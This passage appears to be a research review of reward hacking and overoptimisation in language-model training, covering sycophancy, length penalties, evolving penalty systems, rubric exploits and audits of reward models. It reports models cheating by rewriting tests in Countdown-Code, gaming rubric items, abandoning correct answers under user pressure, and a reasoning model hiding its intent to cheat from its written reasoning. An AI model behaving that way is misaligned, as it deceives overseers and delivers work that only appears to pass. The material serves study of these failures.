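Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated the two behaviours more cleanly. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?", and a good model should resist this pressure and keep its answer. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right one, and a good model should follow the evidence and change its answer.

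Researchers trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to keep correct answers under pressure, using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. After this training, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in to pressure on a fact-checking dataset called EX-FEVER fell by 33 percentage points. But the rate at which it corrected its own mistakes when shown evidence fell further, by 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 49 when the user presented it as an opinion.

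On PopQA, however, the same kind of training made Llama-3.1 give in less often, by 42 points, and follow evidence more often, by about 10. The training made three of the four models give in less often on all four datasets, but in nine of those 12 combinations of model and dataset, it also made the model worse at using at least one form of evidence, sometimes by only a few points. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had rarely given in before the training, and gave in more often afterwards on all four datasets.

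Adding examples of justified changes of mind helped. On EX-FEVER, Llama-3.1 then gave in 26 points less often without getting worse at following evidence. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the joint training did not improve both behaviours. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same neurons and attention heads drive both, which helps explain why suppressing one often weakens the other.

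These experiments used fine-tuning rather than a penalty in the reward, but a penalty that counts every change of answer as flattery would create the same incentive. Even an instruction can have a similar effect. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested system prompts that told models to resist sycophancy and mentioned only the user. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to adopt a position endorsed by a source described as reliable. In frontier models, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87.

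### Shorter answers and flattery

When a user objects, a model may give in or may correct a real mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the balance between the two also depends on how long the reply is allowed to be. A model with room to reason first can treat even an uninformative objection as a prompt to check its work, and a length penalty removes some of that room.

Length and flattery are linked in ordinary advice as well. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. An AI judge labelled 39% of the responses as endorsing the poster. Among responses to the same post, the endorsing ones were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% confidence interval 109 to 140), after adjusting for differences between models.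 This is unsurprising, since telling people they were wrong usually takes some explanation.

A length correction may therefore encourage flattery. At roughly four characters per token, the 124.5-character difference is about 31 tokens. The milder penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' training experiment, 4 points per 100 tokens, would give the typical endorsing response an advantage of about 1.2 points. A penalty on flattery, in turn, would tend to make answers longer, and developers might then add a length penalty that partly offsets the flattery penalty.

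The evidence for this link is observational and depends on how one measures flattery. The researchers also had each model's separate one-word verdict on whether the poster was at fault. Responses from models that cleared the poster were only 15 characters shorter, a difference that chance could explain. The verdict and the judge's label agreed in 72% of cases, so a model could condemn the poster in one reply and endorse them in the other.

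Other work suggests that flattery can accompany either shorter or longer responses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training a model to sound warmer made it more sycophantic but shortened its responses from 877 characters to 734. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy that learned to exploit a reward model's preference for either verbosity or flattery came to exploit the other too. In that case, a length penalty might reduce flattery.

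Lamparth and colleagues' own run with a length penalty produced no significant change in sycophancy, but it was a weak test of this link. When challenged, the policy abandoned 58% of its correct answers without the penalty, 65% with the milder penalty and 60% with the stronger one. The original model had already abandoned 65%, which left limited room for an increase. The test also measured how often the policy gave in to an objection, not whether it endorsed someone's bad behaviour, which was the form of flattery associated with shorter answers in the Reddit responses.

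## Penalising exploits as they appear during training

Developers usually choose a penalty before training begins, so it covers only problems they have already thought of, and the policy may find an exploit that nobody expected. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system that looks for exploits while a model is training and writes penalties for them. The researchers tested it on a counselling chatbot and a model that writes short stories, two tasks where no program can check the answers.

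### How Dynalize works

The main reward still comes from an ordinary reward model. At each training step, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 32 prompts. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer receives 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts, along with their scores. It looks for flaws in the responses that scored above their group's average, because training reinforces those responses.

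The proposer may then write one new penalty, in the form of a short description that a judge can check on a single response. It must have seen the flaw in responses to at least two prompts, and a further check rejects any penalty that repeats an active one. The judge, a smaller language model, compares every response with all the active penalties. The reward becomes

reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × (number of active penalties that apply)

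A penalty stays active until no sampled response triggers it. All of this happens in the background, so training never pauses for a new penalty.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer a response with a half-point lead about 62% of the time. One penalty therefore cancels only a small lead, but several together can cancel a large one.

The effect of a penalty also depends on how common the habit is, because training compares each response with its group's average. Suppose 8 of the 16 replies to a prompt open with "Okay" and each receives a 0.5-point penalty. The group's average falls by 0.25, so those eight replies lose 0.25 points relative to the average and the other eight gain 0.25. If 15 replies open with "Okay", each of them loses only 0.03 points relative to the average. If all 16 do, the penalty has no effect. It is therefore important to penalise a habit before it appears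 in nearly every reply.

However, the proposer is unlikely to notice a habit while it is rare. If responses were independent, a habit found in 5% of them would appear under at least two of the 16 sampled prompts about 47% of the time, and a habit found in 1% would do so about 4% of the time. A rare but dangerous reply, such as harmful advice to a patient in crisis, could go unnoticed for a long time. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can act only on exploits that the policy already shows.

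### Results on counselling and stories

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight language model, for 200 steps on each task, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize. They measured quality with two outside benchmarks. In MindEval, a language model plays a patient for ten turns, and a judge rates the counsellor from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge rates stories, giving a total score from 0 to 100.

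| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model only | Stories, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Benchmark score at step 200 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, both policies improved at first and then got worse while the reward-model score kept rising, which is the usual pattern of overoptimisation. With Dynalize's penalties, quality peaked higher and fell less. Dynalize's average quality late in training was above the best quality reached without it, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have done as well. Quality still fell from its peak in both Dynalize runs, which suggests that the penalties slowed overoptimisation but did not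 end it.

About half of the late gain on MindEval came from one of its five criteria, whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. The average score on this criterion was 2.52 without penalties and 3.66 with them. A large gain here is expected, because the penalties mostly target such templates. Scores on the other four criteria rose by 0.19 to 0.35 points.

The same language model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patient and judged the conversations, so it might have favoured replies that avoided the flaws it had identified. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and their ratings showed late gains of 0.46 and 0.64 points. Only GLM 5.2 judged the stories. The researchers also ran each condition only once, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between training runs.

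Longer conversations did not solve the problem on their own. In a further test, the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. It could therefore have given lower scores to replies that repeated the same opening. Quality still rose and then fell without penalties, and the proposer found some of the same habits.

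### The habits behind the high scores

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The policy also developed such habits in its written reasoning, which the reward model never scored. In the story task, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum from which the prompts came rose from 1% to 59%.

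The proposer wrote 20 penalties for counselling and 15 for stories. The counsellor asked several questions at once, restated at length what the patient had just said, offered lists of options, and credited patients with insights they had not expressed. In the stories, villains abandoned their beliefs after a short speech, the stakes became cosmic, and late twists revealed that the hero's misdeed had saved lives.

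At the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average was below two. These counts come from the judge that applied the penalties during training, so they would exclude any flaw it could not detect. The word "Okay" is easier to count. Under Dynalize, it spread as it had without penalties until a penalty explicitly covered it, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the spread.

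Many of these habits are harmless in a single reply. A counsellor may reasonably begin with "Okay" now and then, but it becomes a problem when most replies begin that way. The judge scores one reply at a time, so it penalises every instance, including those that a good counsellor would keep.

The penalties could also have side effects. More than half of the 20 counselling descriptions penalise extra length, so together they act partly as a length penalty. Two penalise hedging, including disclaimers before an observation about the patient. Lamparth and colleagues found that a strong length penalty made a model overconfident, and a direct penalty on hedging might do the same. The counsellor's clinical accuracy rating was higher with the penalties than without them, but MindEval does not measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

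Some of the penalties also overlap. Five of the 20 are differently worded penalties for explaining why a technique works or why a symptom matters. If three of these applied to the same passage, the reply would lose 1.5 points instead of 0.5. A short explanation that a patient would find useful could then lose the reply more points than the reward model adds for it.

### Retraining the reward model

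Developers could also use the discovered habits to repair the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They chose preferred responses that triggered no penalty and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model, and paired each with a response to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty. They added the roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model.

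The new reward model's accuracy on test comparisons was 78.61%, against 78.48% for the old one, so this measure showed almost no difference between them. The MindEval score of a policy trained on the new model again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising.

They also ran Dynalize with the new reward model, and the proposer wrote 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the earlier ones. One of the new exploits was ending a conversation with a single curt word, such as "Night." The corrective pairs may have caused this. Many of the original penalties were for long replies, so the preferred responses in the new pairs were probably shorter, and the new reward model may have learned to give shorter replies higher scores. Comparing how the two reward models score replies of different lengths would test this explanation.

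Several of the old habits also came back. "Stacked multi-part questions" appears in both lists under the same title, as do long restatements and menus of options in some form. So the corrective pairs don't seem to have removed all the biases they targeted. The lists don't show how much each habit declined, because they record which habits the proposer found, not how often each occurred.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new exploits even after developers correct specific biases, so penalties need to follow the policy as it changes. This counts against any fixed list of penalties, including Dynalize's own list if developers reused it for another reward model. In the original counselling run, the policy kept producing new habits, and the proposer was still adding penalties at step 187 of 200. Dynalize improved quality by responding to these habits throughout the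 run. Much longer runs might produce exploits that the proposer cannot recognise.

One round of retraining is also a limited test of the alternative, because developers could collect new comparisons repeatedly as the policy changes. This would cost more than writing penalties during a single run.

### Exploiting written criteria

Dynalize uses written criteria only to subtract points, while other developers build the whole reward from a rubric, which is a checklist for a particular prompt. A language model grades each item, and the reward is usually the weighted share of items that the response satisfies, with negative weights acting as penalties. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but a policy can still exploit each item separately.

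Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, give the example of a rubric item that asks for a "well-organized" answer. A policy can satisfy it on every prompt by opening with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that easy items can also make up for a missing important one. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care and 2 points for each of five minor items. An answer with the emergency advice and two minor items earns 9 of the 15 points, while one that omits the advice but covers all five minor items earns 10.

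In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric items for which the model had just begun to get credit and asked three leading language models whether it deserved that credit. On medical questions with the weak grader, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A common grading mistake was to give full credit to a response that met only one part of a two-part item.

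Better grading did not make up for what the rubric left out. After training in the medical domain with the strong grader, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

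Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that these rubrics contained too few penalties. About 90% of the weight was on positive items, which reward a response for including something, and less than 9% was on negative items, which penalise errors or unwanted content. During training, the policy satisfied more of the positive items but got slightly worse at avoiding what the negative items penalise. This evidence is correlational, because they did not train a policy on a rubric with more negative items. Negative items are also hard to write in advance, because an answer can be misleading or bloated in many ways. Dynalize avoids some of this difficulty by writing them after seeing the policy's responses.

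A policy may find an exploit especially early if the exploit tends to accompany good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus for one irrelevant trait to a rubric-based reward. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. In instruction-following tasks, the exploit took hold around step 116 when the bonus was for certain words, and around step 478 when it was for self-praise. Early in training, successful answers had contained the favoured words slightly more often than unsuccessful ones, and self-praise much less often.

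This fits the covariance measure from the Gaussian model, in which a trait spreads faster if it accompanies other things the reward favours. A trait that accompanies good answers is also the hardest to penalise without losing quality. An exploit that appears late can still do great damage. In the healthcare task, training with the self-praise bonus reduced the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without any bonus raised it to 47.4.

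Yang and colleagues tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by removing a random 30% or 50% of the items at each training step, with the same items removed for all responses to a prompt. They tracked quality with a stronger judge that was not used in training. In science, the policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the items removed. In medicine, the average score late in training was 28.2% with the full rubric and 30.1% with items removed. As with Dynalize, quality still declined, but more slowly.

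Some of Dynalize's benefit may come from this kind of variation, since its list of penalties also changes. Baldo and colleagues did not compare it with a fixed list of the same penalties, which would have shown how much the changes matter. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs a rubric's defects before training begins.

### Penalising cheating in Countdown-Code

Grading is much easier when the exploit leaves an unmistakable trace. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small programming task with this property. The model must combine a given set of numbers, using each one once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 13 from 2, 3 and 7 with 2 × 3 + 7. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it, so it can pass by solving the problem or by changing the problem or the test.

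The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A response counts as cheating if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward. Six of the eight models did not learn to cheat when the researchers trained them directly with reinforcement learning. The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat and gave them about 15,600 worked examples written by another model. About 1.2% of these examples contained cheating. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated more than 96% of the time.

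Khalifa and colleagues used this model to compare remedies. Their penalty gave a correct solution 1 point, a cheating response 1 − p and a failed attempt 0, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. They also tried two instructions that forbade tampering with the test. For inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that it could use the loophole and removed this permission afterwards. Finally, they removed the cheating examples before the first stage of training.

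| Remedy | Cheating | Performance on the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Milder instruction | below 20% | settled near 40% |
| Stricter instruction | below 20% | fell to zero |
| Inoculation prompting | below 20% after removing the permission | fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | below 20% | recovered and kept improving |
| Removing cheating examples first | near zero | about 78%, the highest |

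The instructions reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but they also damaged real performance, which measuring cheating alone would not have shown. Increasing the penalty also reduced cheating on other programming tests. The share of apparently successful solutions that relied on cheating fell from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

These penalties worked even though cheating always earned more than an honest failure. GRPO helps explain this because it compares each response with the average for its group. Suppose that, of eight responses to a problem, two are correct, three cheat and three fail. With p = 0.25, each cheating response earns 0.75 while the average is 0.53, so training reinforces cheating. With p = 0.75, each earns 0.25 while the average is 0.34, so training discourages it. This agrees with the finding that larger penalties worked better. But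 if no response in the group is correct, cheating scores above average at any of these settings. The penalty's effect therefore depends on the model being able to solve enough of the problems honestly.

### How much depends on exact detection

In Countdown-Code, every cheating response has to alter something that an honest solution leaves alone. A program can detect this by comparing the files before and after the response, without knowing the answer to the problem. In the experiment, the penalty applied to every case of cheating and never to a correct solution.

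Cheating in Countdown-Code is also wrong by definition, so discouraging it cannot remove a trait that makes answers better. In the Gaussian model, a correction raises the true return when the targeted trait goes with worse responses. Tampering fully meets that condition, while length, hedging and agreement do not. Because Countdown-Code combines exact detection with a purely harmful target, its results cannot show which of the two matters more.

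A small calculation suggests that detection accuracy matters a good deal. If the detector misses a random fifth of cheating responses, their average reward at p = 0.75 rises from 0.25 to 0.40. In the group of eight above, the overall average also becomes 0.40, so training no longer discourages cheating on average. Non-random misses would be worse, because if the detector always overlooked one kind of cheating, that kind would earn the full point and training would reinforce it.

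Wu and Tang (2026) tested a less exact detector in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They let two small models rewrite the tests for programming problems, and asked a language model whether each response seemed to exploit the evaluation. Penalising the flagged responses reduced cheating from 99.9% to 31.6% in one model and from 78.9% to 23.6% in the other, though substantial cheating remained. Both models also solved more problems honestly than without the penalty. The comparison with Countdown-Code is loose because the models and tasks differ, and because Wu and Tang's paper is inconsistent about whether the penalty was applied during training or only afterwards.

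Another advantage of comparing files is that it checks what a model did instead of relying on the model's own account. Khalifa and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a reasoning model, under stronger optimisation pressure, came to hide its intent to cheat in its written reasoning but still cheated at a high rate.

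## Why reward-model scores do not predict the trained policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs in a fixed audit set that it ranks correctly. A reward model can have high accuracy despite a serious flaw. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses are bad, and a reward model gives these the top score but ranks all other pairs correctly. It misranks only pairs that contain one bad response and one acceptable one, which make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%, of random pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%.

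Best-of-N selection with this reward model returns a bad response whenever at least one of the N candidates is bad. The chance of that is 1 − 0.99^N, which is 15% for 16 candidates, 47% for 64 and 92% for 256.

A second reward model might rank the better half of responses correctly and always above the worse half, but order the worse half at random. A quarter of random pairs come entirely from the worse half, and it gets half of those wrong, so its accuracy is only 87.5%. But with 64 candidates it picks the best one practically every time, because it only misorders responses that would be discarded anyway.

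### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for the true reward and labelled the data for training smaller proxies. The true score rose, peaked and fell as selection or training moved the policy away from the reference model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the results for best-of-N fit the curve

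gain in true reward = d × (a − b × d)

which peaks at d = a ÷ (2b). The constants a and b differ between proxies, and an accuracy figure does not reveal them. Lambert and Calandra (2023) called the wider problem "objective mismatch" in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Developers train the reward model to predict preferences, train the policy to raise the reward, and then judge the policy on other tests, and success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next.

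Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much accuracy does reveal. They trained ten reward models from the same language model of 8 billion parameters, flipping a different share of the preference labels at random for each. Each reward model in turn played the true reward while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used collection of response pairs, and the share of the possible gain that the policy achieved:

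share of gain = (true return after training on the proxy − starting return) ÷ (true return after training on the true reward − starting return)

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Lamparth and colleagues report that a moderate KL penalty raised the PPO correlation to 0.67. Wen and colleagues also report Kendall's coefficient, which implies that the more accurate of two reward models led to the better policy about 83% of the time under best-of-N and 73% under PPO, compared with 50% by chance.

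A reward model's accuracy may predict the trained policy's performance less well in practice, because random label flips produce reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, whereas real ones also differ in systematic biases, such as scoring long answers higher.

Better audit sets helped only a little. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlations by at most about 0.05. Drawing the audit responses from the policy's starting model did not reliably help, though this did not test responses from the trained policy. Under PPO, the most informative pairs compared very good responses with middling ones. This fits the opening example, where only the ranking near the top mattered.

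Wen and colleagues also worked out when accuracy would be enough. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Let k be the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the proxy. Each point of proxy reward gained through selection then brings k points of true reward on average, and the relation to accuracy simplifies to

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√k) ÷ π

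An accuracy of 75% gives k = 0.5, and 98% gives k = 0.996, so under these assumptions a reward model with 98% accuracy should be almost perfect. The model in the opening example has 98% accuracy but usually picks a bad response from 256 candidates, because all its errors are at the top of the scale. The experimental results also differed from the formula's predictions. With one reward model as the true reward, the true score hardly fell as selection became stronger, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

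Lamparth and colleagues describe a well-known experiment in which Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used each of four reward models to train a 13-billion-parameter policy. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average on later tests, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the averages differed by only 1.2 points, each came from a single run, and the experiment used a lower KL penalty for the larger reward models. This evidence is too weak to show that a higher benchmark score makes the trained policy worse.

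Reward models with nearly the same accuracy can also produce different policies. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that further training changed a reward model's accuracy by at most one point, yet human raters found the resulting policy significantly more useful. Baldo and colleagues' retrained counselling reward had almost the same accuracy as the original but mostly different exploits.

RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor to RewardBench in which reward models must pick the best of several responses. One part of the test depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. RewardBench 2 reports that a high score did not always lead to good performance after PPO training when the reward model and the policy came from different base models.

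### Accurate rewards and slow training

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor choice for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) explains this with reward variance, which measures how much scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. The size of a training step depends on the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not capture because it depends only on their order.

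Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Reward A scores them 0, 0.01 and 0.02, which is the right order. Reward B scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, which puts the best response second. If training can adjust each response's probability directly, the true return at first rises in proportion to the covariance between the scores and the true rewards. That covariance is 0.0033 under A and 0.133 under B, so the true return initially rises 40 times as fast under B, even though B ranks the responses less accurately.

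The advantage does not last. Without a KL penalty, training on B ends with the policy always giving the middle response, whose true reward of 0.5 is no better than the starting average. Training on A ends at the best response, but only after a very long time.

Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem here. Razin and colleagues therefore put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale before comparing them. Variance can still be low after rescaling, because a reward model may give good and bad responses very different scores in general but give nearly equal scores to the responses this policy produces.

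They prove that the time needed to raise the true return by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. A second proof shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost entirely inaccurate one is fast, provided that reward scores one good response highly enough. This proof assumes exact training steps and a separate adjustable parameter for every response, which no language model has.

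The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. The researchers trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. They also made a sixth, artificial reward by shrinking the gaps between true scores while keeping their order. The table shows three of the proxies, the artificial reward and the true reward.

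| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half the data from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, no data from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The artificial reward raised the true return more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy did better than the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true return correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

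These correlations come from only a few rewards, and Razin and colleagues built one of them to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so accuracy was bound to look like a poor predictor. With longer training, the true return under the proxies levelled off sooner and could fall. Perfect accuracy is enough for best-of-N, because selection uses only the order of the scores. GRPO should reduce the problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small gaps. The main experiments used the RLOO algorithm, which does not do this.

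The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the largest true gain differed from one language model to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained on it increased the reward it assigned the most, but did not make the largest true gains.

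A bias correction can also change the variance of the reward scores. In the Gaussian worked example, deleting the length term narrowed the spread of the scores, so training on the corrected reward would start more slowly. Developers who compared policies trained on the two rewards for the same number of steps could mistake this slower start for a change in which responses the reward scores highly.

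### Why small errors and KL penalties give no guarantee

A small average error in the reward model does not guarantee a good policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proved that for any fixed level of average error above zero, some data distributions allow the optimised policy to do badly, and that a KL penalty does not remove the problem.

The earlier example, in which the reference model gives a certain response once in 10,000 tries, shows why. The proxy scored that response five points too high, which adds only 0.0005 points to the average error, yet at β = 0.5 the ideal policy gave it 69% of the time. For the ideal policy to give it less than 1% of the time, the reference model would have to give it less than about once in 2 million tries. The average error would then be around 0.000002 points, far too small to detect with any ordinary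 audit set.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that KL penalties can fail in a more extreme way when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above x points is 1 ÷ x². A policy could behave exactly like the reference model except for a small probability of giving a response from the extreme tail.

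| Size of the error | How often the reference model gives such a response | How often the new policy does | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1% | over 100 | 0.13 |
| over 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion | 0.1% | over 1,000 | 0.02 |

The second policy gains ten times as much proxy reward as the first for less than a sixth of the KL divergence. Continuing in this way makes the proxy reward arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. The true return hardly improves, because the policy changes only a tiny share of its responses. A KL penalty does not help, whatever its weight.

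If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve, the chance of an error above x falls roughly as exp(−x²/2). The KL penalty for favouring extreme responses therefore grows with x², while the gain in reward grows only with x, so beyond some point the penalty outweighs the gain. Kwa and colleagues found that the errors of the public reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed like this. Their theorem therefore describes a failure that could occur with some rewards, but that they did not observe in current ones.

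### Two length corrections under selection

These results concern a fixed reward. Lamparth and colleagues also tested whether an audit can mislead developers about an edit to the reward. They applied each of two published length-bias corrections to five reward models.

The first correction, by Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length across all responses in a collection and subtracts it from the scores. The second, by Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), compares the reward model's internal activations for long and short responses to the same prompt and removes the direction in which they differ. Three of the researchers who ran the re-test also helped create the second correction.

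A small language model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest, before and after correction. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers fitted the corrections on one group of prompts and tested them on another.

Curve subtraction reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, a success by the usual measure. That correlation is calculated across responses to different prompts, but best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the correlation within prompts. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often an AI judge preferred the response selected after correction to the one selected before.

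| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After curve subtraction | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve subtraction | Win rate, removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 8B from RewardBench 2 | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
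| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Curve subtraction made scores depend more strongly on length within prompts for three of the five reward models, and all three now favoured short responses. The win rate fell significantly below 50% for two models and rose slightly but significantly above it for two others. Removing the direction weakened the dependence on length for all five models and improved the win rate for four. For the fifth, the RewardBench 2 model, it lowered the win rate more than curve subtraction did.

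On the mathematics problems, curve subtraction increased the within-prompt dependence on length for four of the five reward models, this time in favour of long responses. With the RewardBench 2 model, the share of selected answers that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction raised accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% with the oldest reward model and changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points with the others. The mathematics results therefore give little support to that method's success on AlpacaEval.

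Differences between prompts could explain why curve subtraction erred in opposite directions. General requests that need long answers may tend to get higher scores, as in the earlier two-prompt example, so subtracting the curve would overcorrect. Harder mathematics problems may need longer solutions and get lower scores, so subtracting the curve would reward length. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation.

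The comparison also favours the second correction, which was designed around long and short responses to the same prompt. The re-test used curve subtraction at its standard strength, so a weaker version might have avoided the losses. Huang and colleagues had reported good results, including gains of 7 to 9.5 percentage points in length-adjusted win rates for policies trained on corrected rewards. The pooled correlation still fails as a test, because it indicated success whether the selected responses got better or worse.

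### What no audit score can show

A better statistic than the pooled correlation would have revealed some of these failures. Lamparth and colleagues' first theorem is about what no statistic of this kind can detect. It covers every score that depends only on the responses in the audit set, their features, and their rewards before and after the correction, such as accuracy or correlation with length. The theorem holds even if the score also uses the true reward of every audit response.

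According to the theorem, there are four reference models for which every such score is identical, but the same correction has a different outcome with each: success, success with a side shift, bias substitution and overcorrection.

The proof uses the Gaussian model. The true reward is quality, the proxy is length + confidence + quality, and the correction deletes length. In the audit set, the three traits are uncorrelated. The four reference models differ only in how length correlates with confidence (ρ) and with quality (s) among their responses. Deleting the length term changes mean confidence by −ρ ÷ β and the true return by −s ÷ β. With β = 4, this gives:

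| Reference model | ρ | s | Change in confidence | Change in true return | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.125 | success |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.125 | +0.125 | success with a side shift |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | −0.0625 | bias substitution |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.125 | overcorrection |

Nothing in the audit set depends on the reference model, so any score that developers compute from the audit set is the same in all four rows. Adding more responses or features, or using a better formula, cannot make the score differ between rows.

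The argument depends on keeping the audit set separate from the policy. If developers draw the audit set from their own reference model and know β, they can reweight each response by exp(reward ÷ β) to imitate the optimal policy before and after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this and count it as evaluating the policy with old responses. Reweighting works poorly when the optimised policy favours responses that the reference model rarely gives, because it cannot add responses that are missing from the sample.

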